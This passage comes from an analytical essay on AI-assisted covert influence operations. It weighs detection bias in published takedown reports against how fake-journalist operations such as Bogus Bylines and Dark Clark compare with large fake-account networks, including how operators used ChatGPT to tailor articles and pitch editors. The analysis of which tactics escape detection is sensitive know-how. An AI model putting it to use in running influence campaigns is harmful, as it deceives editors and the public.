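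Five cases are too few to support a conclusion, and their dates aren't comparable. The Malaysian platform's X accounts may be much older than its website. The table's figure for LKM runs to the first signs of coordination, but Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the network probably lasted at least 11 weeks longer. The figures for the smaller networks run to publication, which may have come weeks after the company banned the accounts.

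A bigger problem is that published cases leave out undetected networks. Suppose that in one year investigators expose 10 of 100 small networks, after an average of three months, and 90 of 100 large ones, after an average of six. Small networks would look twice as quick to find in the published cases, although 90 of them would still be running. The bias can also go the other way, so nobody can correct for it without knowing how many networks remain hidden.

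Larger networks may also be run more carelessly. An operator that sells likes and views in bulk has less reason to make every persona convincing than one that depends on seven journalists. Suppose 80 of 100 large networks and 20 of 100 small ones are careless, and investigators expose 20% of careless networks and 1% of careful ones each month, whatever their size. In the first month, they would expose about 16 large networks and five small ones. Large networks would seem about three times as easy to find, even though size had no effect on detection.

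Running more personas also creates more chances to slip, which could explain part of any real effect. If each persona has a 1% chance of exposure every month, independently of the others, the first exposure takes about 15 months on average with seven personas, but only about one month with 1,000. Large networks would therefore be discovered sooner even if nobody linked two accounts, but one exposure would not reveal the rest of the network. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, according to the user's own report, but OpenAI still found related accounts posting weeks later.

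AI companies see only their own customers. Anthropic notes that it may catch an operation while the operator is still building it, but cannot see the operation once it is live. It found one surveillance company preparing more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently before anyone had used them. The company's use of Claude exposed this fairly large network early, and the number of accounts may have played no part in its detection.

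Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. A network of a thousand fake accounts is notable for its size, but a small network usually needs something else to be included, such as a state sponsor or articles in real newspapers. The small networks in these reports may therefore be unusually ambitious.

Planted networks would give better evidence. A platform could let researchers run harmless personas in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, all prepared with equal care, and record when its staff found the first and last accounts in each group. Because the researchers would know about every group, they could also count those that escaped detection.

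### Seeking reach through publications or through volume

Bogus Bylines allows a comparison of both approaches within one operation. The operation's seven journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, roughly six or seven a month. Its social media comments typically drew fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, and CNA reports that many of these came from the operation's own accounts.

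The operators had ChatGPT edit each draft to fit a publication's submission rules and then write an email to the editor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes how one article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a local newspaper in Florida. The publisher did not check who had written it because it came through PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. Being published through PeaceVoice and the newspaper could give a single persona credibility that new X accounts could not, however many the operators created.

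One persona didn't have to fool an editor, because it posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, where anyone can publish without prior review. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that another outlet, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles.

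Dark Clark used real people as well as invented ones. According to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026), a fake manager called Mia Clark recruited staff in Latin America for a research center that supposedly studied the region's relations with India. The staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

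The same operators posed as education officials in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ reports that Polish media covered one such event and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. This helped make Dark Clark the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their other claims of success are doubtful.

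Large networks often drew little engagement relative to their volume. LKM published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views for one politician, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the operator had designed the system to inflate such numbers.

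The Breakout Scale exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It measures how far content spreads between communities and media, so one article in a regional newspaper can reach Category Four while a thousand accounts with a modest following on X stay in Category One or Two. KJZZ reports separately that OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach a wider audience than campaigns that relied on fake accounts.

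Social media accounts can still reach many people if they already have an audience. The six Fish Food tweets came from the same prompt, but one received more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received only 57 from an account with 827. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than its official accounts had. In these cases the existing following probably affected reach more than the number of personas did.

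The two approaches also leave different evidence. Seven journalists form only 21 pairs, too few for the tests that pool weak evidence across a large group. But each journalist published about 14 long articles on average, mostly about the same war, which gives an investigator much more text to compare than a few short posts. Dark Clark's researchers would be harder to link by style because they were different people. An investigator could instead link them through their payments and their memories of Mia Clark.

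Losing one persona damages a small network more than a large one. If editors expose one of seven journalist personas, the operator loses a seventh of its bylines and risks an investigation of every outlet that published them. IntelEye could have replaced 100 lost active accounts from the 9,000 it had not used.

An operator can combine the approaches by having many accounts promote a few planted articles, as the Bogus Bylines operators tried to do. This might bring the articles more readers, but the commenting accounts then share a set of obscure links that lead back to the journalists.
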